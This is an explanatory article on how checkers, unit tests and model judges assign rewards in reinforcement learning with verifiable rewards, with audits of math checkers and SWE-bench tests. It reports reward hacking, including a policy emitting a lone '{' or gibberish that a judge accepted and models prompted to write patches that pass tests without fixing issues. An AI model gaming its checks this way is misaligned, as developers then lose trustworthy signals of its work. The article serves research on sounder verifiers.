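# Human-written verifiers and answer checkers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

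## What is a verifier, and how does its verdict train a model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks with a definite outcome. It is central to making "reasoning models", which write a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

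A verifier is anything that turns a model's response into a reward. Most verifiers in RLVR are checkers, which are ordinary programs with fixed rules. Others are model judges, which are language models that grade responses. Checkers come in four main kinds. An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response to a math problem and compares it with a stored answer. A test suite runs a program the model wrote and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A proof kernel, such as the one inside the proof assistant Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules of the logic. A format or instruction checker examines the form of a response, such as whether it stays under a word limit or puts its answer between the required tags.

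### One training step

A training step begins with problems from a stored collection. The model being trained, called the policy, samples several responses to each problem. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. Because sampling is random, some rollouts may reach the right answer while others miss it. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it does not. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which comes to more than five million verdicts.

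The training program still has to turn these ones and zeros into changes of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A common way is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group and computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. The update makes a rollout's tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any muddled reasoning that came before it. To limit how much the policy changes, a clipping rule caps how much a single update can gain from shifting a probability, and a penalty called the KL term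 grows as the policy drifts away from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts and two are correct. With a perfect checker, the mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

If the checker rejects one of the two correct rollouts, perhaps because the policy wrote 1/2 where the stored answer is 0.5, the mean reward falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331. The accepted rollout then gets an advantage of about +2.65. The rejected one gets about −0.38, the same as the six wrong rollouts, so the update makes a correct solution less likely.

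| Verdicts on eight rollouts, two of them correct | Advantage of accepted rollouts | Advantage of rejected rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct ones accepted | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One correct one rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Both correct ones and one wrong one accepted | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| All eight rejected | none | 0 |

A mistaken acceptance can do more damage on a hard problem. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the checker accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. A correct rollout would get the same advantage if it were the only one accepted. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

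The verdicts also set the size of the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update on one problem, before clipping and the KL term, is a direction multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The direction leads away from the average rejected rollout and toward the average accepted one. The update is strongest when the verdicts split evenly, because the standard deviation is largest then. In the example, the mistaken rejection shrinks the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.331. It also distorts the direction, because a correct rollout is now among the rejected ones.

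When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. By the usual convention, which *ExTra* (2026) sets out, the program gives every rollout an advantage of zero, and only the KL penalty can still change the weights. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight is silent with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is about 10% for a problem the policy solves a quarter of the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty.

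Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with solve rates measured on Llama-3.1-8B. In a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted identical rewards in 58.77% of 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra problems and discards the uniform groups until the batch is full. That helps with problems that are too easy or too hard, but a checker can also cause silent groups. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a policy that solves the problem every time gets eight zeros and learns nothing from it.

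Developers vary the method. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, omits the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. The advantages in the example would then be +0.75 and −0.25. A wrong verdict would still enter the calculation in the same way.

### Measuring a verifier's errors

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects. Subtracting both rates from one gives J, a measure of how much signal a noisy verifier carries. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. The checker that rejected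 one of two correct rollouts had a precision of 100% and a recall of 50% on that group.

Real math checkers err in the same direction, though less sharply. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used ones in *From Accuracy to Robustness* and found precision above 99% and an average recall of 86%. Nearly every response these checkers accept is correct, but about one in seven correct responses goes unrewarded.

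Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, depends on the policy as well as the verifier. A verifier that misjudges 10% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones has 90% precision when half of the policy's responses are correct, but 50% when only a tenth are. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports different precision for two model judges but cautions that each graded a different policy, so part of the gap may have come from the policies.

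All four measures also require some agreement about what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi define errors against the reward that the designer intended, which they note is already a choice. A lucky guess is a true positive if the designer only wants the right final answer, but if the designer wants valid reasoning, it is a false positive that no answer matcher will detect.

### The parts that people supply

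A verifier has three parts, all supplied by people. The reference is the trusted item that a response is checked against, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a formal statement of a theorem. The comparing program decides whether the response agrees with the reference. The harness extracts the answer from the response, runs the code, and enforces limits on time and length.

The documentation for a software library from Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for this kind of training, has a compact example. It loads GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with stored answers. A parser cuts the final answer out of the model's response. A short function then strips the blank space from both ends of the two strings and returns 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. That function would reject "1,000" if the answer key had "1000". (The library itself uses "harness" more widely, for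 everything that controls how a model interacts with a task.)

The policy receives only the reward, so errors in any of the three parts are indistinguishable to it. Errors in the harness are easy to overlook. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting answers can by itself shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a training program that allowed Lean 15 seconds to verify each proof and counted anything slower as a failure. A valid proof that took 16 seconds to verify would have earned zero, the same as an invalid one, even though Lean's logic was correct. Gupta and Joshi identify write access as another source of error, because a policy that can modify the verifier's files or the environment it runs in may be able to change the verdict directly.

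### Where the method came from

Before RLVR, most reinforcement learning on language models used human feedback. People compared pairs of responses, and developers trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. They then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. This method suits requests with no single right answer, such as explaining a concept clearly.

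The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for refining language models. It kept the older method's training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. Lambert, who was on the team, recalls in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that they had planned to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" fitted better because a unit test can check a program even when there is no single correct answer to match. Lambert also lists earlier work, from 2022 onward, that trained models on the correctness of their answers, including STaR and VinePPO.

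The first RLVR collection had 29,946 prompts, which is small by later standards. About half were math problems with stored answers, and the other half were instructions with a checking function for each type of constraint. A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned none. The team trained with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6, and its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5. The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable rewards, but GSM8K results were better without them.

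*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a learned reward model rather than a verifier. It warned that training algorithms treat the reward as fully correct, although no one can guarantee that it is reliable. It cited the PRM800K data set, in which about 20% of the labels were wrong even though trained annotators had labeled it carefully.

A year later DeepSeek dropped learned reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy finds responses that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. R1-Zero therefore learned from rules that checked math by matching answers and code by running test cases, and that also rewarded putting the reasoning between the right tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school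 mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The full R1 model used reward models for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

### Coverage and authorship

*DeepSeek-R1* also argues that learning from outcomes lets a model find methods that no person has shown it, while imitating human reasoning limits it to the level of the human examples. But people still wrote most of the checkers or supplied the references, so a model's gains may be limited by what the checkers cover and by who wrote them.

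The case for a bound starts from the premise that a checker tests only part of what matters. Lambert illustrates unit tests with a Fibonacci function and three assertions, on inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returned the right values for those inputs and zero for all others would pass. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) makes the general point that a test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, so a policy can pass it and still be wrong on the rest. Some fields have no checker at all. In *What is RLVR?*, the opening of an online reference book, Kyars argues that the more verifiable a task is, the more it can be improved, and gives writing as an example of a barely verifiable task.

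However, recognizing a solution is often much easier than finding one, so a checker's author need not know how to solve the problem. Lambert observes that verifiable problems are useful for training even when nobody has the exact solution in advance, and a proof kernel can accept a proof that its programmers could never have found. On this view, the checker's author limits which questions the policy trains on but has much less influence on how good the answers can get.

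## How do math answer checkers decide, and which correct answers do they reject?

A math answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, normalizes it (rewrites it in a standard form), and compares it with the stored answer. A correct answer can fail at any of these steps.

### From response to verdict

Developers usually instruct the policy to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's widely used checker *Math-Verify* searches the response with a list of text patterns, starting with the most specific answer formats. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first. It keeps the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression.

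During conversion, the program removes units and formatting commands and rewrites irregular notation, such as `\frac13` for one third. A parser then turns the text into an object in SymPy, a free computer-algebra program. The program then compares the two answers, starting with quick tests such as whether the strings are identical. If those fail, it compares numerical values to a set precision, so that 0.333333 can match 1/3. It can also subtract one expression from the other, simplify the result and check whether it equals zero.

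Suppose a response ends with `\boxed{\frac{2}{4}}` and the stored answer is 0.5. The strings differ, but Math-Verify extracts the fraction, converts it to a number and finds that the two values are equal.

Checkers reject some correct answers deliberately. Math-Verify rejects the response 1 < x < 2 when the stored answer is the interval (1, 2), although both describe the same numbers, because a policy could copy an inequality from the question without solving it. It accepts the response (1, 2) when the stored answer is 1 < x < 2. Hugging Face also recommends switching off the repair of malformed LaTeX when the verdict serves as a reward, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX. An answer with malformed LaTeX may therefore fail in training even if it would pass on a benchmark where repair is switched on.

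The same training script can reward different answers depending on which packages are installed. In TorchRL, a reinforcement-learning library from PyTorch, the reward code for the MATH data set compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed. Otherwise, it strips surrounding whitespace and compares the answers as strings.

Switching checkers can change scores substantially. Hugging Face regraded 3,751 models on 1,324 hard math problems for *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). The old checker looked for one particular closing sentence, so it found no answer in a response that ended with a boxed 5 instead. It also treated "k = 1" as different from "1". Math-Verify marked 61 more answers correct per model on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because those models usually box their answers.

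### An audit of four checkers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured such failures by rewriting stored answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a period. A rewrite that keeps the meaning is still correct, so any rejection of it is a false negative, and no person has to judge it. Xin started with 4,990 answers: 2,990 from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, and 2,000 synthetic ones, added because forms such as sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in those collections. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that deliberately changed the meaning, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

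| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer descended from DeepSeekMath's code | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | Unreduced forms it could not parse (52%) |
| Math-Verify set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

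The SymPy cascade, which is simpler than Math-Verify, tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison with a tolerance, then symbolic algebra. It never rejected an equivalent answer that it could parse. It failed only by returning no verdict, as it did for every set and every unreduced form. A developer would therefore need to fix the parser rather than the comparison.

The ranking in the table is less reliable than it looks because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it was designed to handle. The string normalizer was not designed to handle sets or unreduced forms, so its score excludes the 2,696 rewrites of those kinds, all of which it rejected. Counting them as failures would lower its acceptance rate to about 87%, roughly the same as the cascade's. Leaving out the synthetic answers also brings the two rates close together, at 87.8% and 88.3%.

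The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 equivalent pairs. About a quarter of those pairs used forms that the plain-expression setting does not cover, so part of the disagreement comes from using a setting on unsuitable data, which is an easy mistake to make. Xin notes that papers almost never state which configuration they used, so two teams that both report using Math-Verify may have rewarded quite different answers.

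With the LaTeX setting, Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a period or a line break. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of that setting's failures. Xin concludes that most of the problem is simple text cleaning, which is easy to fix, rather than LaTeX's difficult grammar. However, the 93% partly reflects the choice of tests, since half of the rewrites concerned whitespace and punctuation. Rewrites involving sets failed at almost the same rate as these (37.5% against 37.2%), but there were far fewer of them. Real policies will produce their own mix, and Xin did no training runs to measure how much these failures matter. Xin also calls the LaTeX setting the library's default, whereas Hugging Face describes a default that tries both LaTeX and plain expressions.

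The audit also found a false positive with an exact threshold. The cascade accepts a number if its relative difference from the stored answer is at most 0.0001:

relative difference = |response − stored answer| / |stored answer|

The cascade accepts a number that differs from the stored answer by at most 0.01% of that answer. It therefore accepts 10,001 when the stored answer is 10,000, but rejects 5,001 when the stored answer is 5,000. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade accepted all 206 whose stored answer was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest, while the other three checkers rejected all 1,287. A relative tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals, but the error it allows grows with the answer. For a counting problem whose answer is one million, the cascade would accept any whole number within 100 of it.

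### Rules and model judges on real responses

Xin's rewrites show which forms of a correct answer a checker rejects. Huang and colleagues measured how often a policy writes such forms, using responses to problems from four math collections. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled each response by comparing it with the stored answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The average recall of 86% quoted earlier matches the simplest of the three checkers, which mainly compares strings. The other two, which parse LaTeX and include Math-Verify, averaged 92% and 93%.

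Recall was lowest on Skywork-OR1, the hardest collection, at 78% to 88%. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the stored answer was π/4. Another gave n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the stored answer used the symbol for choosing four items from n. Recall was also lower for stronger models, apparently because they solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms.

The rules missed far more correct answers outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, a collection that includes physics and finance, precision stayed at 98% or above, but recall fell to between 35% and 58%. Math-Verify recognized only 47% of the correct responses.

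A model judge can recognize many correct answers that rules miss. Huang and colleagues therefore built hybrid verifiers, in which Math-Verify judges first and a small language model reviews only the responses Math-Verify rejects. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with different verifiers supplying the reward. The table gives the best score from each run. The math columns are averages over six tests, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

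| Source of the reward | Math, trained on DeepScaleR | Math, trained on Skywork-OR1 | GPQA-Diamond, trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With an off-the-shelf judge | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| With general-verifier, a judge that another team trained | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the team's own fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

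The bottom row is surprising because the team had made this judge by fine-tuning the off-the-shelf one, which improved its grading. On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised average recall from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73%. But when the fine-tuned judge was used for training on DeepScaleR, its reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o, grading samples of the policy's responses during training, found no matching improvement and later a steep decline. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The score of 55.6 comes from the run's best point, so it understates the damage. On the science collection, training with the same judge left the policy slightly worse than before.

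The team then tested judges directly with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of answers that contained only an empty symbol. The off-the-shelf judge accepted 23.6% of them, yet its training run showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a judge that is safe with one policy may fail with a stronger policy.

Huang and colleagues had better results with xVerify-3B, a judge that Chen, Yu and colleagues introduced in *xVerify* (2025). It gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, and it accepted only 0.2% of the empty symbols. When it supplied the reward in a hybrid verifier, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning makes a judge easier to mislead, because text in the response can influence it. This cannot be the whole explanation,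 since general-verifier also writes out its reasoning and was misled by some of the same tricks, yet training with it produced good policies.

### Counting and repairing wrongful rejections

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked for false negatives on a larger scale. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each problem in a version of Big-Math, and a common rule checker called Prime Verifier graded them. Two other language models then reviewed the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed the check. Both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The team read 200 of those 87,000 and found only one that was wrong.

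Wrongful rejections made up 38.5% of the rejected responses and roughly a tenth of all the model's responses. The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the stored answer, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

These rejections also remove problems from training. In the early steps of a GRPO run on difficult problems, Prime Verifier rejected every rollout for about 50% of the problems, while the language-model reviewers rejected every rollout for only 35%. For the difference, about 15% of the problems, the policy had produced at least one correct solution but learned nothing from it because all the rewards were zero.

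The team's remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that reviews only the answers Prime Verifier rejects. It adds about 6% to training time. The team trained two policies, one with TinyV and one without, on 5,000 problems known to cause false negatives.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: rules alone | Qwen2.5-7B: with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rules alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
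| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The two policies gain an average of 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems the team chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.2 points for one policy and 1.6 for the other.

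### When the stored answer is wrong

All of these measurements use the answer key as the standard of correctness. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o to compare each response with the stored answer and not to solve the problem. A precision of 99% therefore means that accepted responses nearly always agree with the key, but it doesn't measure how often the key is right.

When the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects correct responses and rewards any that repeat the key's mistake. A model judge that compares responses with the same key will tend to make the same errors.

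There is little good evidence on how common wrong keys are in math data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected answers marked wrong to use as false keys in a training experiment. It found that 16.4% of them were correct and had been rejected either because the stored answer was incomplete or because the equivalence check had failed. The figure mixes these two causes and covers only rejected answers, so it is not the share of keys that are wrong. Xu and colleagues mention finding three problems with wrong keys during their review, but they did not search for them systematically. The 20% error rate in PRM800K, mentioned earlier, is for labels on individual reasoning steps, not final answers. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the only remedy that worked for wrong keys was rechecking the labels.

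### Why a much better verifier adds only a little

Chen and colleagues found that, on the math responses in their own test set, Math-Verify was right 86.7% of the time and a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify 96.2%. *Cooper* (2025) reports a similar gap on another test, with 79.9% for Math-Verify and 89.4% for a trained verifier. The reported gains in training are smaller. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the source of the reward added only 0.8 points. The best hybrid in Huang and colleagues' DeepScaleR runs added 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time.

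This is partly because the rules already handle most of the answers in math training data, which developers often filter for easily matched answers. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify had a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 99.5%. Adding the off-the-shelf judge raised recall to 96.8% but lowered precision to 98.6%. If half of the policy's responses are correct, these figures imply that J, the measure of how much signal a verifier carries, rises only from 0.93 to 0.95. The gap between verifiers looks larger on test sets with more answers that are hard to match.

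The policy also adapts to the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a policy learned to box its answers to pass Math-Verify. Math-Verify then rejects fewer correct answers, so a more flexible verifier helps less. The adaptation is incomplete, however. On Xu and colleagues' difficult problems, Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average during training.

A verifier can also have high accuracy but low recall. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts label responses to 3,989 advanced questions in mathematics and the sciences. Given the full responses to the math questions, the largest xVerify model they tested was right 83.0% of the time but recognized only 54.1% of the correct responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, recognized 92.0% of them, but its overall accuracy was only 78.2% because it accepted more wrong ones. If most responses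 to hard problems are wrong, a verifier can be accurate while rejecting nearly everything, including the rare correct responses that are most useful for training the policy.

The tests at the end of training may understate the improvement. Xu and colleagues graded MATH, AMC and Olympiad with Prime Verifier, the same checker whose rejections TinyV was correcting, so a policy that had learned to solve problems with awkward answers could still lose marks for how it wrote those answers. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, where the gains were 10 and 6 points.

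None of these experiments distinguishes between the explanations. But if the main reason is that rules already recognize most correct math answers, a better verifier should help more where they recognize fewer. The science results fit this prediction. Math-Verify missed more than half of the correct science responses, and adding general-verifier raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 3.6 points, compared with 2.0 and 1.9 on the two math collections. The difference is small, though, since 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond is only about seven questions.

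## What do unit tests let through, and what do they wrongly turn away?

A math answer checker evaluates one final answer, whereas a test suite checks a program's behavior on a few chosen inputs. A wrong program passes if its errors occur only on other inputs, and a correct program fails if the tests require something that isn't in the problem statement.

### From a program to a reward

For a typical programming problem, the harness runs the policy's code in a sandbox, isolated so that faulty code can't damage the rest of the system. The program earns the reward only if it passes every test within the time limit, so a program that fails one of fifty tests gets the same zero as one that doesn't run. Developers usually hide the tests from the policy, as *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes.

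Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a whole number is prime, and the tests cover 2, 7 and 8. A function that returns true for 2 and for every odd number passes all three tests and earns the full reward. But it also returns true for 9, and it is wrong about 26 of the numbers from 1 to 100. Ten inputs drawn at random from that range would expose it about 95% of the time. However, a function that is wrong about only one of those hundred numbers would pass ten random tests about 90% of the time. Good test writers therefore pick inputs where errors are likely, such as zero, an empty list or the square of a prime.

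HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from 2021, shows how much a small test suite can miss. HumanEval+ (2023) used the same problems with about 80 times as many tests, and models' pass rates fell by up to 29%. HumanEval is less useful for comparing models today. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of code quality, the strongest models score close to the maximum, and the problems are probably in their training data.

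The same weakness appears when the tests supply a reward. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, compared two checkers on 20 programs for HumanEval-style tasks, 4 correct and 16 wrong. Both checkers accepted the correct programs. The deliberately weak one, which relied on visible tests, also accepted all the wrong ones, while the stricter one, which had hidden tests, rejected them all. Ray wrote the wrong programs to expose this weakness, so the result shows that a weak checker can accept wrong programs but not how often a policy would write them.

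Adding tests requires knowing the right output for each new input. Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 competition problems with human solutions. They generated new inputs and kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on its output. Sometimes a solution previously marked correct failed a new test, which could mean the test was invalid, the old label was wrong or the problem was unsuitable. The team discarded doubtful cases and ended up with 2,723 problems.

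The sandbox can also change a verdict. When Chambon and colleagues ran programs on the same machines that were doing the training, other work competed for the processors. They reran unchanged programs and ranked their speed against a fixed set of human solutions, and the programs' positions shifted by 41.2 percentage points on average. They moved execution to a separate cluster. A plain pass-or-fail reward depends less on exact timing, but a correct program that runs close to the time limit could still fail on a busy machine.

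### Tests for repairs to real software

In many coding tasks, the policy has to repair an existing project rather than write a program from scratch. The best-known collection of such tasks is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python repositories, the shared folders that hold a project's code and its history. The model receives an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and the code from before the developers dealt with it. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The developers' own accepted change is called the gold patch.

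The tests for each task mostly come from the pull request that proposed the developers' fix, known as the gold patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the gold patch is applied, which indicates that these tests detect the problem. The second group passes both before and after the fix, and catches patches that break something else. A model's patch has to pass every test in both groups.

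Running the tests before and after the fix confirms that they distinguish the old code from the gold patch. Because this procedure tries no other patches, it doesn't show whether the tests would reject a partial fix or accept a correct fix that differs from the gold patch.

Training sets use the same scheme. SWE-smith inserts bugs into working code, so its gold patches just remove them. R2E-Gym takes real changes from projects' histories.

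### Wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how many tasks accept a wrong repair. Rajan instructed a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for faults. A second model then wrote short scripts that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a passing patch gave a different result from the gold patch on any input.

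| Model writing the patches | Tasks that accepted a patch differing from the gold patch on any input | Tasks where the difference appeared on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

All three rows used the same tests. The rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% because Sonnet 5.5 is a stronger model and found gaps that Sonnet 4 had missed. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs. In the version that saw part of the gold patch, the tests for 35 of the 49 tasks accepted a differing patch in at least one run. Such rates depend on both the tests and the model attacking them, so a more capable policy may find more to exploit in tests that seemed adequate for a weaker one.

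A policy in training has no access to the gold patch, so the 32.0% figure is closer to its situation. But the attacker could propose only three patches per task in each run, and it received no reward for success. A policy makes many more attempts, and each success makes similar attempts more likely.

Developers can often fix a bug in several valid ways, so a patch that differs from the gold patch may still be correct. A person read the 20 passing patches from Sonnet 4 that were not copies of the gold patch. Counting only those the reader considered hacks lowers the rate from 22.4% to 16.3%. Nobody read the patches from Sonnet 5.5. All 49 tasks come from just two of the 12 repositories.

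Comparing patches with the gold patch also removes some false alarms. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the gold patch, 31% of its "wrong" patches that passed the tests were the gold patch. Rajan suggests that the model may have memorized the fix, or that the shortest passing patch is often the correct one.

Training data shows what tests have let through in practice, outside deliberate attacks. The SWE-smith team released 5,016 trajectories, which are records of an agent working on a task, and used them to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept only trajectories whose patches passed the tests, so the tests determined what the model learned from, as a reward would. Rajan examined 873 of these patches, all with different text from the gold patch. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue describes.

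Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 19.4% and judged that 60 patches, or 6.9% of the 873, were wrong fixes. Another model disagreed about some of them. Both models judged 6.4% of the patches wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. The same procedure gave a rate of 5.4% for 485 patches in R2E-Gym's data. No person labeled any of these cases. Models from a single family wrote the test inputs and gave all the verdicts, so they may share blind spots.

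Some of the wrong fixes would matter to users. One patch set a web cookie for every subdomain of a site even though the user had chosen the option meant to prevent that. Another removed a login service's requirement for an encrypted connection. The reviewers also found 15 harmless cases in which the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. As with wrong answer keys in math data, the reference in these cases does not match the task.

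If the unclear cases count as correct, the tests had about 93% precision on these SWE-smith patches. Huang and colleagues found more than 99% for math answer checkers. The comparison is rough, because Huang and colleagues measured agreement with an answer key, whereas Rajan's reviewers looked for errors that the reference tests had missed. Rajan did not test whether such errors harm the trained model, but cites a GRPO experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points.

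Newer data may contain fewer mistakes. Rajan's procedure identified wrong fixes in 2.3% of 384 rewarded rollouts in Open-SWE-Traces, which the chip company NVIDIA released in October 2026. It confirmed errors in only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) on the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a recent coding benchmark. But TestJack, another audit of DeepSWE that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined. The two audits covered different models and attempts, and used different standards. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a lower bound.

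### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks with unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and the final set contained 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair tests remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

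The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported `get_annotation`, a function that the developers had created for their own fix but that wasn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that did the same job with a differently named function would fail before any test ran.

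In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked behavior that the task description left out. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three issues with one function in a single pull request. The task described only one of them, but its tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for repeated failure, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or about 16% of all 500. The audit did not review the other 362.

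Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly request. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. A test with an unstated requirement can reward a model for remembering a project's history rather than for understanding the problem.

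Such a test can also distort training. If no rollout in a group chooses the required name, the policy learns nothing from the task. If one does, GRPO reinforces it and penalizes the others, including any that fixed the bug equally well.

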